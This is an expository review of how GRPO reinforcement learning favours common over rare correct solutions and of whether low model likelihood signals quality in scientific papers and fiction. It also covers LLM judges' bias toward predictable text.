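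### Learning from a group of attempts

The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats three steps:

1. The model samples a group of attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0.
2. The method converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).
3. An update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A correct attempt stops contributing once its probability has risen by a set limit, often 20%, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

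If one of 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong attempt's is −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct attempt's advantage is 1 and each wrong attempt's is −1. Training therefore reinforces a lone success much more strongly than a success on a problem the model solves half the time. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that training reinforces the lone success just as strongly when it was a lucky guess.

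If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When a model solves a problem on average once in 512 attempts, 94% of groups of 32 contain no correct solution.

In the variance example, 2% of the model's programs use Welford's method and the rest use the textbook formula. Only Welford's method passes the stricter tests, so slightly under half of groups of 32 contain a success. Suppose instead the tests accept both methods and a few programs fail because of unrelated bugs. Every working program then has the same positive advantage, so the textbook formula receives about 49 times as much total credit as Welford's method. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) identifies this as a general property of GRPO, in which a type of solution receives more credit simply because it appears more often in the group.

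### What rare solutions add to pass@k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows the effect of raising p by 20% on a problem the model solves half the time and on one it solves once in 512 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 before and after | pass@512 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| 1/512 | 0.20% → 0.23% | 63.2% → 69.9% |

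On the first problem, the increase helps a user who takes a single answer but not one who can check 512. On the second problem, it barely helps a user who takes a single answer but raises pass@512 by 6.7 percentage points. Improving pass@k for a large k therefore depends mostly on solutions with a probability near 1/k.

### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested whether GRPO makes rare correct solutions more likely. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, so a lucky guess cannot pass as a proof. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. On 200 other theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@k for k up to 16, but for large k the trained model did worse than the starting model.

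To find out why, He et al. took the first 800 training theorems and ranked the 32 attempts at each by probability under the starting model. They then checked whether training had raised the probability of each correct proof. The likelier a correct proof was at the start, the more often training raised its probability, and it almost never did so for the rarest ones. They call this rank bias.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for likely proofs:

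r = R × [1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G]

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and rank 1 is the most likely attempt. With 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of about 0.76 at rank 1 and 1 at rank 32, while wrong attempts get 0. When nearly all the attempts are correct, this reward can even make the most likely proofs less probable. If only the attempt at rank 32 fails, the 12 most likely proofs get less than the group average and so have negative advantages.

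A second remedy is to update the model twice on each batch of attempts instead of once. The first update can bring the likely proofs to the 20% limit, so the second acts on the rarer ones.

| Training | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates | 8,065 |

Each run went through the theorems once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it. The best version improved on the starting model by only 3.7 percentage points, but this was more than twice the gain from default GRPO. The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty alone prevented the loss at large k but improved little on the starting model. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

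### The optimiser or the gradient

He et al. point out that GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely proofs. Raising a proof's probability by 20% counts as much for a rare proof as for a common one, and it requires shifting less probability for the rare one. They therefore suspect that the bias towards likely proofs comes from the optimiser, which turns the objective into changes to the model's parameters.

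Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute a similar effect to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. An answer *y* with advantage A(y) contributes on average

A(y) × p(y) × ∇ log p(y)

where ∇ log p(y) is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The factor p(y) appears because the model samples the answer that often. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each of three answers: a correct one with probability 50%, another correct one with 5% and a wrong one with 45%. Each score changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward, 0.55. The scores of the two correct answers therefore rise at rates of 0.225 and 0.0225, and the gap between them widens although the verifier rewards both equally.

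*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO. A correct solution that the model does not sample also tends to lose probability, because the sampled solutions gain probability and all probabilities must sum to one. *ReCo* (2026) identifies a further cause within individual answers, where GRPO's formula gives extra weight to token choices whose probability has already risen.

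When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, as in ideal preference training. This keeps the ratio between a rare correct answer and a common one the same, so the ideal policy has no rank bias. Both explanations of rank bias describe ways that training falls short of this ideal.

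The gradient explanation accounts well for solutions that the model rarely samples. It explains the Lean experiment less completely, because that experiment measured only sampled proofs with the same advantage as other correct proofs in their group. Common proofs may resemble one another, so that an update on one also raises the probability of the others. He and colleagues compared probabilities only before and after the whole run, so later training could also have undone some early gains. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates on some problems increasingly lowered the likelihood of correct solutions to others, which they call negative interference. Neither study separates the optimiser's effect from the gradient's.

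Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. GRPO raised pass@1 in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark but lowered pass@k for large k in ten of them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

A change of strategy may explain part of that fall. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually switched to it during training. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate. Training can thus reinforce a strategy that works well on some problems and carry it over to others where a different one works better.

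### Problems with a low success rate

Some remedies give more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the weight that different objectives give to a problem the model solves with probability p. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average pass@1, which gives every problem a weight of 1. GRPO gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), and maximising the average of log p gives a weight of 1/p.

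| Success rate | Standard | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives a problem that the model almost always solves as much weight as one that it almost never solves. Maximum likelihood concentrates on hard problems, and its gradient combines the pass@k gradients for every k, each weighted by 1/k. A practical version divides by the group's average reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In tests with two Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, this version had higher pass@k than both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight cases, and its pass@1 matched or exceeded GRPO's.

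Nguyen and colleagues take a simpler approach and train only on problems where the model's greedy answer is wrong. They also change the penalty to discourage the model from forgetting answers it used to give. For large k, their method beat GRPO in all 12 of their comparisons and beat the starting model in nine.

Both methods should help when the only correct solution to a problem is rare, as with Welford's method under the stricter tests. Neither gives a rare solution more credit than a common one when both are correct.

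### Rare wording and rare strategy

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should protect rare strategies, but the probability of an exact text does not show whether its strategy is rare. In the paper's example, two attempts apply the quadratic formula to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One writes out √(25 − 24) and the other goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2, so the texts differ but the strategy is the same. Factoring the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy.

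The unlikeliness reward ranks attempts by the probability of their text, so a proof could earn the bonus just for being oddly phrased or long.

Hu and colleagues instead have a larger language model read all the attempts at a problem and group them by strategy. They then divide each attempt's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of attempts in its group and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly group size reduces the advantage. Suppose five of eight attempts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring, and two fail. Each correct attempt has a GRPO advantage of 0.58, so the advantages total 2.89 for the formula and 0.58 for factoring. With α = 1, the total for each strategy is 0.58.

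The division also applies to failures, so a wrong attempt that uses a common strategy gets a smaller penalty than one that uses a rare strategy. The later method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* avoids this by redistributing credit only among correct attempts.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k for k from 1 to K.

| Benchmark | Start, K = 64 | GRPO, K = 64 | Rare strategies, K = 64 | Start, K = 256 | GRPO, K = 256 | Rare strategies, K = 256 |
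|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| MedCaseReasoning (medicine) | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

At K = 256, ordinary GRPO scored below the starting model on three of the four benchmarks. Weighting by strategy scored above GRPO on all four, but it only tied the starting model on Humanity's Last Exam, and the gains in medicine were tiny. For two other models, the method had or tied for the highest area on the mathematics and physics questions.

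To check whether the trained model used more strategies, the researchers collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems and sorted them into distinct methods. In 32 attempts per problem, the trained model used more of these methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five methods, compared with two before training. The comparison does not include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding rarity.

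The judge can group attempts wrongly, especially when strategies overlap. The method also cannot reward a strategy that is missing from the sample. These experiments used eight attempts per problem, and a strategy that the model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 85% of such sets of eight.

### Counting the groups that succeed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rare action must succeed before a model learns it. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a locked chest on 80% of tries unless the lock has changed, which happens in 5% of games. Only a hammer works then. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice.

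The researchers varied how often players in the training games switched after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then applied a version of GRPO, with 102,400 attempts per run. When players switched in at most one of every 232 such decisions, the model didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs. Training rewarded using the key, which usually works, and reduced the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

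The puzzles had nine rules of this kind, and runs tended to learn to switch on all of them or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Although reward cannot directly reinforce an action that the model never tries, it can reinforce a general skill that makes the action more likely.

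The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If each attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such attempt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is the pass@k formula with N in place of k. Summing this probability over all groups in a run gives the expected number.

| Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns to switch |
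|---|---|
| About 10 | 1 in 10 |
| About 35 | 1 in 2 |
| About 80 | 9 in 10 |

A second success in the same group adds little, so many small groups work better than a few large ones. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. The larger groups covered just 400 problems, so if 5% of those have a changed lock, only about 20 groups could contain a successful switch. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times, all ten runs learned the switch.

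More training also made an apparently unlearnable action learnable. At one decision in 232, runs with four or eight times as many attempts learned the switch 15 times out of 20, almost exactly as the count predicted.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this small synthetic world, in which all nine rules share one skill. It also depends on the training settings, and a lower learning rate raised it by a factor of two to three. The largest model had only 85 million parameters. Still, the outcome depended on the number of successful groups in all 12 variations of the training method that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried.

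### What the starting model already solves

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published reasoning models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all the starting models already wrote out long reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times.

On 300 physics problems, the starting models solved 85% of the problems that the trained models solved, and the trained models solved 83% of those that the starting models solved. Much of the difference between the two sets of solved problems is therefore probably due to chance. Yang defines reach as the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four mathematics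 and physics problem sets.

Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only five as newly solvable after training. The starting model found a correct answer to 87 of the 144 when given 56 more attempts.

Most of the improvement came from two other sources. On problems where the starting model often ran out of tokens, the trained model finished in time more often. On other problems that the starting model already solved sometimes, the trained model was right more often. In 26 such cases where one step made the difference, the starting model had written that step in at least one of its other answers.

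The strict definition of reach leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but where it sometimes ran out of tokens. These problems account for about a tenth of the total gain for most of the models, and about a third for those whose starting model often hit the token limit. Longer training may also matter, since two of the five new solutions came from a model trained for 3,000 steps. These 20 models mainly became more reliable at what they could already do, but this does not mean that reinforcement learning can never find new solutions.

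### Solutions that a model can give but seldom does

A model may be able to produce a solution that it rarely samples. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six open-weight models logic puzzles with two to six valid solutions. Each model had a default solution that it gave far more often than it would have by choosing randomly among the valid ones.

In symbolic puzzles with six valid solutions, the three main models gave the least common one in only 4% to 10% of their answers. When the researchers added clues that left only one solution valid, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time, however rarely they had chosen it before. On puzzles in ordinary language, all six models found non-default solutions about as reliably as the default.

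Because clues also make a puzzle easier, this shows that the models can reach the other solutions, but not that they considered them when answering freely. The results were less uniform on three planning tasks. For example, Hou and Tang found that cued success on non-default solutions was within ten points of that on the default solution for five of six models in graph colouring, but for only three of six in scheduling meetings.

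The default depended partly on search order. In the symbolic puzzles, the models had to match five items to five values. Their answers most often agreed with a search that starts with the item with the fewest possible values and tries values in the order listed. On new puzzles, this search matched 26 to 45 percentage points more answers than one that takes the items in name order. Reversing the order of the values, both in the list and in the facts, moved the main models' answers towards the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 points.

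The frequency of an answer in training text cannot easily explain this, because the labels were arbitrary and reversing their order changed the default. The models may still have learned the search habit from text. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since the default in Olmo 3 7B Think was already strong before that stage, and the stage did not clearly change it.

Shuffling how the symbolic puzzles were presented made the valid answers much more varied, while asking the model to choose at random had almost no effect. Shuffling did not help with scheduling, where the model usually defaulted to the earliest possible time.

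Prompts that bring out rare solutions could in principle supply the successes that reinforcement learning needs. Yang tried a related idea by training an 8-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems, with hints in the prompts about how to set up each problem. The hints changed what the model wrote during training, but on new problems it scored about the same as a model trained without them. The run lasted at most 60 updates, so longer training might give a different result.

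## Whether low likelihood is a sign of valuable work

Even if most excellent outputs are improbable, they may be outnumbered by poor outputs that are also improbable. A proof checker can identify a rare correct proof, as it did in He and colleagues' Lean experiment, but scientific ideas and stories usually have no such check. Without one, people may be tempted to treat low likelihood itself as a sign of value, because breakthroughs tend to surprise almost everyone.

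### The base rate

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 1% of them are excellent, and 70% of the excellent ones fall in the least likely tenth. Bayes' rule gives the share of that tenth that is excellent:

P(excellent | improbable) = P(improbable | excellent) × P(excellent) / P(improbable) = 0.70 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.07

The lowest-likelihood tenth contains 700 excellent outputs and 9,300 others. An output from this tenth is 21 times as likely to be excellent as one from the rest, where only 300 of 90,000 are. Low likelihood would therefore be a good guide to where to look for excellent outputs, but 93% of the outputs accepted on that basis alone would not be excellent.

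Now add a verifier that passes 95% of excellent outputs and 2% of the others. In the least likely tenth it passes 665 excellent outputs and 186 others, so about 78% of what it passes is excellent. The result depends heavily on how many of the excellent outputs are improbable in the first place:

| Share of excellent outputs in the least likely tenth | Excellent before the verifier | Excellent after the verifier |
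|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 78% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% |

If the least likely tenth of outputs contains 10% of the excellent ones, likelihood doesn't help predict excellence, and the verifier does equally well on any tenth. If it contains only 5%, low likelihood is a sign of worse work, because excellent outputs are half as common in that tenth as they are overall. Famous cases such as move 37 cannot show what the actual percentage is.

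### How surprising papers fare

Zhang and Evans have the most data on this question, although they studied papers written by people, not model outputs. They measured the perplexity of most abstracts with four small open models, which ranked the abstracts similarly (rank correlations of at least 0.93). The first three rows of the table give the difference between two groups' average perplexities in standard deviations, and the last row gives a correlation. The ranges are across the four models.

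| Comparison | Sample | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that scientists nominated as surprising, against unsurprising ones | 33 and 20 papers | 0.92 to 1.31 |
| Papers on breakthrough lists for 2024, against all papers | 33 listed papers | 0.44 to 0.68 |
| Award-winning AI conference papers, against other papers | 127 winners among 10,766 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Average reviewer rating | 7,880 conference papers | 0.03 to 0.07 |

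Perplexity correlates much more strongly with surprise than with quality. Its correlation of 0.07 with ratings accounts for about half a percent of their variation. Someone who always guessed that the paper with higher perplexity got the higher rating would be right about 51% or 52% of the time. The link was clearer among the best papers. An abstract with twice the perplexity of another had 44% to 67% higher odds of a rating in the top 5%.

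The awards are a real example of the base-rate problem, since only 1.2% of the papers won one. A randomly chosen winner had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen non-winner 56% to 58% of the time. If perplexity followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the largest of the four effects would put about 16% of the winners in the tenth of papers with the highest perplexity. Only about 1.9% of the papers in that tenth would be winners.

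The breakthrough lists came from *Nature*, *Physics World* and *Chemical & Engineering News*. The average perplexity for each list would rank in the top 15% to 27% of all papers. Retracted papers also had above-average perplexity. Three of the four models gave the breakthroughs a higher average than the retracted papers, but with Llama-3-8B the retracted papers averaged 11.99, compared with 11.79 for the breakthroughs and 9.19 for all papers.

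Reviewers disagreed slightly more about perplexing papers. By one model's perplexity scores, the gap between a paper's highest and lowest rating averaged 2.22 points in the most perplexing fifth of papers and 2.12 in the least perplexing fifth. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Reviewers also used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" more often when writing about perplexing papers. In a separate set of 297,101 papers scored with GPT-2, journals were more likely to take either an extremely long or an extremely short time to accept a perplexing paper.

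Perplexing papers in the natural and social sciences appeared more often in journals at both extremes of impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Zhang and Evans's odds ratios imply that doubling an abstract's perplexity had these effects:

| Journal's impact factor | Change in odds | Change in odds, adjusted for field, length and date |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | +46% to +60% | +53% to +63% |
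| Bottom 5% | +41% to +65% | +8% to +24% |

The adjustments hardly affected the link with top journals but removed most of the link with the weakest ones, so the pattern of outcomes at both extremes is less symmetrical than it first appears. The pattern also varies by field. When perplexity doubled, the odds of a top journal nearly tripled in agricultural sciences but fell by about 4% in engineering and mathematics.

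Within the top 5% of journals, however, more perplexing papers received fewer citations, with correlations of about −0.12. Zhang and Evans suggest that surprising ideas take longer to gain acceptance. They also note that perplexing papers get a larger share of their citations from other fields, which they regard as a sign of long-term influence. But the papers date from April 2023 or later, which is too recent to show whether the citations eventually arrive, so the "transformative impact" in the study's title is mostly a forecast.

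In the arts and humanities, the pattern reverses. Doubling perplexity cut the odds of publication in a top journal by 55% to 64% and more than doubled the odds of publication in one from the bottom 5%. Zhang and Evans conclude that surprise is rewarded in the sciences but not in humanistic scholarship. The reversal was weaker after they adjusted for field, length and date. In visual and performing arts, by far the largest of the five fields, a doubling lowered the odds of publication in a top journal by only about 13%. Impact factors may also be a poor measure of success in disciplines where much important work appears in books.

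### The idea or its wording

An abstract can be improbable because of what it reports or how its authors write. Zhang and Evans found that replacing up to ten words with synonyms moved perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, and they conclude from this that perplexity reflects meaning more than phrasing.

But half a standard deviation is larger than the entire gap between award-winning papers and the rest. This doesn't mean the gap is due to chance, since random changes in wording would mostly average out across a group of papers. A consistent difference in style would not average out, and the test can't exclude one because replacing single words leaves the sentence structure and most of the technical vocabulary in place. A stronger test would rewrite whole abstracts in several styles.

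Among papers of equal rated quality, perplexity partly reflects how varied the authors' English is. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) analysed 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for review ratings.

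An example from Zhang and Evans shows how hard it is to tell whether low likelihood comes from a new idea or from unusual wording. In an abstract about glass-forming materials, Llama-3-8B gave the first token of "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about two in a million. The concept may well be new, but the odd plural probably adds to the surprise, since "distortion-sensitive" is more usual English. They also found that words such as "create", "paradigm" and "unprecedented" were more common in perplexing papers, while "compare", "confirm" and "validation" were more common in predictable ones. These words could reflect real differences in the research, or only how strongly authors advertise its novelty.

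Subject matter is another confound. A doubling of perplexity was associated with at least 70% higher odds that a paper had funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and at least 30% lower odds that it had funding from the National Institutes of Health. Zhang and Evans argue that DARPA is good at recognising surprising research, but this analysis did not adjust for field, and medical abstracts often follow a fixed format that makes them easier to predict. Subject matter is less likely to explain the award result, because all of those papers came from AI conferences and the link remained after adjusting for the conference and the length of the abstract.

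### Recognising real results

In another study of scientific abstracts, low perplexity was the better sign. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 recent *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract that changed the results but kept the background and methods. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

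The models chose the real version 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item's topic reached 66.2%. The models were right more often when the two perplexities were further apart. Base models did better than their chat versions, which fits the other evidence that post-training changes what likelihood measures.

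Luo and colleagues tested whether the models were spotting the altered sentences simply because the wording was less natural. They showed the models only the sentences that differed, without the rest of the abstract, and accuracy fell sharply. Awkward wording would have been visible in those sentences too, so the models must have used the background and methods to judge which result was more plausible. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

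The models may not have reasoned about neuroscience as a person would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards and found that they also did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models can learn patterns in general, whether or not those patterns are structured like human language.

BrainBench and Zhang and Evans's findings are compatible because they compare different things. If an abstract gives its results last, the chain rule splits its log-probability into two parts:

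log p(abstract) = log p + log p(results | background and methods)

Both versions of a BrainBench abstract have the same first part, so only the plausibility of the results can separate them. Zhang and Evans compare papers on different subjects, where the first part varies greatly. These invented log-probabilities for four abstracts of 200 tokens show both patterns at once:

| Abstract | Background and methods | Results | Total | Perplexity |
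|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary study, real result | −260 | −40 | −300 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary study, altered result | −260 | −45 | −305 | 4.6 |
| Unusual study, real result | −350 | −60 | −410 | 7.8 |
| Unusual study, altered result | −350 | −68 | −418 | 8.1 |

For each study, the real result is more predictable than the false one, but the unusual study is harder to predict than the ordinary one whichever result it reports. If the unusual study also wins an award, high perplexity is associated with success when comparing different studies, even though low perplexity is associated with truth when comparing versions of the same study.

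The two studies also measure different kinds of quality. BrainBench tests whether models can tell the result a study reported from an altered version, while Zhang and Evans test how people received a study. Models would probably choose wrongly when a result overturned a field's expectations, because the altered version would look more plausible. High average accuracy on BrainBench means that most published results fit known patterns, but models could still do poorly on the few that matter most.

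Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than predicting a result. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well frontier models predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, roughly the same as experts (about 20%), and could not reliably distinguish their correct predictions from their wrong ones. These percentages can't be compared with BrainBench's because the formats differ too much, and random guessing on BrainBench would score 50%.

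Likelihood can also fail to separate the unusual from the impossible. For example, a letter delivered by an astronaut is odd but possible, while a letter delivered by an envelope is impossible but uses words that often appear together. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested many models on contrasts of this kind. Six small models from the Yi and SmolLM families gave the possible event the higher probability in only 23% to 36% of such pairs, well below chance. Someone searching a model's least likely outputs for original ideas could therefore find sensible ideas ranked below nonsense.

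### Novelty in creative writing

Fiction has no correct answer, and readers value originality in it, so low likelihood might be a better sign there. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 professional writers, who gave 8,618 ratings to short expressions in passages of fiction. Half the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it novel and thought it made sense both alone and in context.

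The researchers measured novelty by how rarely an expression's word sequences appear in the trillions of tokens the models were trained on. They converted these counts into a perplexity, which reflects how often the exact wording occurs rather than a neural network's predictions. Each increase of one standard deviation in this perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge the expression creative. But creative expressions were rare, and even in the most novel quarter, about 91% of the judgements were negative.

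Common wording could be creative too. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". A writer praised the line's physical imagery and its foreshadowing of later events, qualities that depend on where it appears in the story. GPT-5's rare phrase about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" did not make sense to the writer in context.

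In text written by models, more novel expressions were less likely to suit their context. Each standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds by about 38% in OLMo-2's passages and about 16% in OLMo's, but novelty had no measurable effect in human passages. Professional authors presumably choose unusual wording for a reason, whereas a model that samples an improbable token may have made a mistake. A positive link between perplexity and value in human work, such as the papers Zhang and Evans studied, may therefore not carry over to a model's improbable outputs.

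Among whole stories, by contrast, those with higher perplexity tended to get slightly lower ratings on almost all of 11 qualities. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected human ratings of 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured perplexity with the base version of Llama-3-8B. The strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness.

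The positive link Saakyan and colleagues found and this weak negative one may both be real. A surprising phrase can improve a sentence, while a story that is hard to predict throughout may be disjointed or badly written. The two studies also used different writers, and an amateur's unusual wording is less likely to be deliberate than a *New Yorker* author's.

Whether low likelihood is a good sign also depends on whose approval counts as quality. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found that canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity, while bestsellers and novels with high ratings on the site Goodreads were more predictable than average. Critics and general readers may want different things from a novel.

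Some researchers have stopped using token probabilities to measure creative surprise. *QUIET* (2026), a test in which models fill in missing parts of stories, explains that a text's surprisal depends mostly on how common its wording is, which can hide whether the idea is original. Instead, it checks that an answer fits the story, then measures how far the answer's meaning is from the average of 12 models' answers. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) measures how much a story's meaning changes, on average, from one sentence to the next. Both measures depend less on wording, but neither treats an idea as good just because it is unusual.

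### Judges that prefer predictable text

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to score outputs instead. If that model gives likely text higher scores than its quality warrants, likelihood will seem to track quality better than it does.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared AI and human judgements of paired chatbot responses. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

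To find out why judges favour their own outputs, Wataoka and colleagues tested open models, whose probabilities they could read. Most of these judges chose the response with lower perplexity more often than people did. The preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. The researchers conclude that judges favour their own outputs because those outputs are predictable to them.

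Earlier work had found similar biases in other tasks. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that AI judges favoured summaries with low perplexity. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges overrated likely texts and underrated unlikely ones when scoring grammar corrections and descriptions of data. Including some of a judge's most biased scores as examples in its prompt reduced this bias.

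Later studies dispute how much predictability explains:

- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge also favoured English over Chinese when that difference was held fixed.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at outputs that were highly predictable to the judge. Judges still favoured their own outputs clearly on programming tasks, but hardly at all on health questions.
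- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge who had written a text changed its score even though the text was identical. Familiarity cannot explain that.

These results weaken the claim that judges favour their own work mainly because it is predictable. They do not refute the simpler finding that judges tend to prefer predictable text, which is the bias that matters here.

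AI judges seem especially unreliable on creativity. Tutone and colleagues' AI judge gave every model-written story the maximum score for creativity, while human raters found no significant difference between the models' stories and people's. The judge's scores fell as perplexity rose for all 11 qualities, including originality and surprise. Its higher scores for AI-written stories could explain part of this pattern, if those stories were also more predictable. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between AI judges' and human reviewers' scores.

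A small bias toward likely text can lead a judge to prefer a conventional output to a better, unusual one. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus the average log-probability per token. An unusual story with a quality of 7 and an average of −2.5 scores 4.5, which is lower than the 5.0 for a conventional story with a quality of 6.5 and an average of −1.5.

A less visible drawback of using such a judge as the verifier in the base-rate example is that it would reject many excellent outputs. Suppose it passes only 50% of the excellent outputs in the least likely tenth, not 95%, and still passes 2% of the others. It then accepts 350 excellent outputs and 186 others. About 65% of the accepted outputs are excellent, which may still look acceptable, but the judge has rejected half of the excellent outputs in that tenth.
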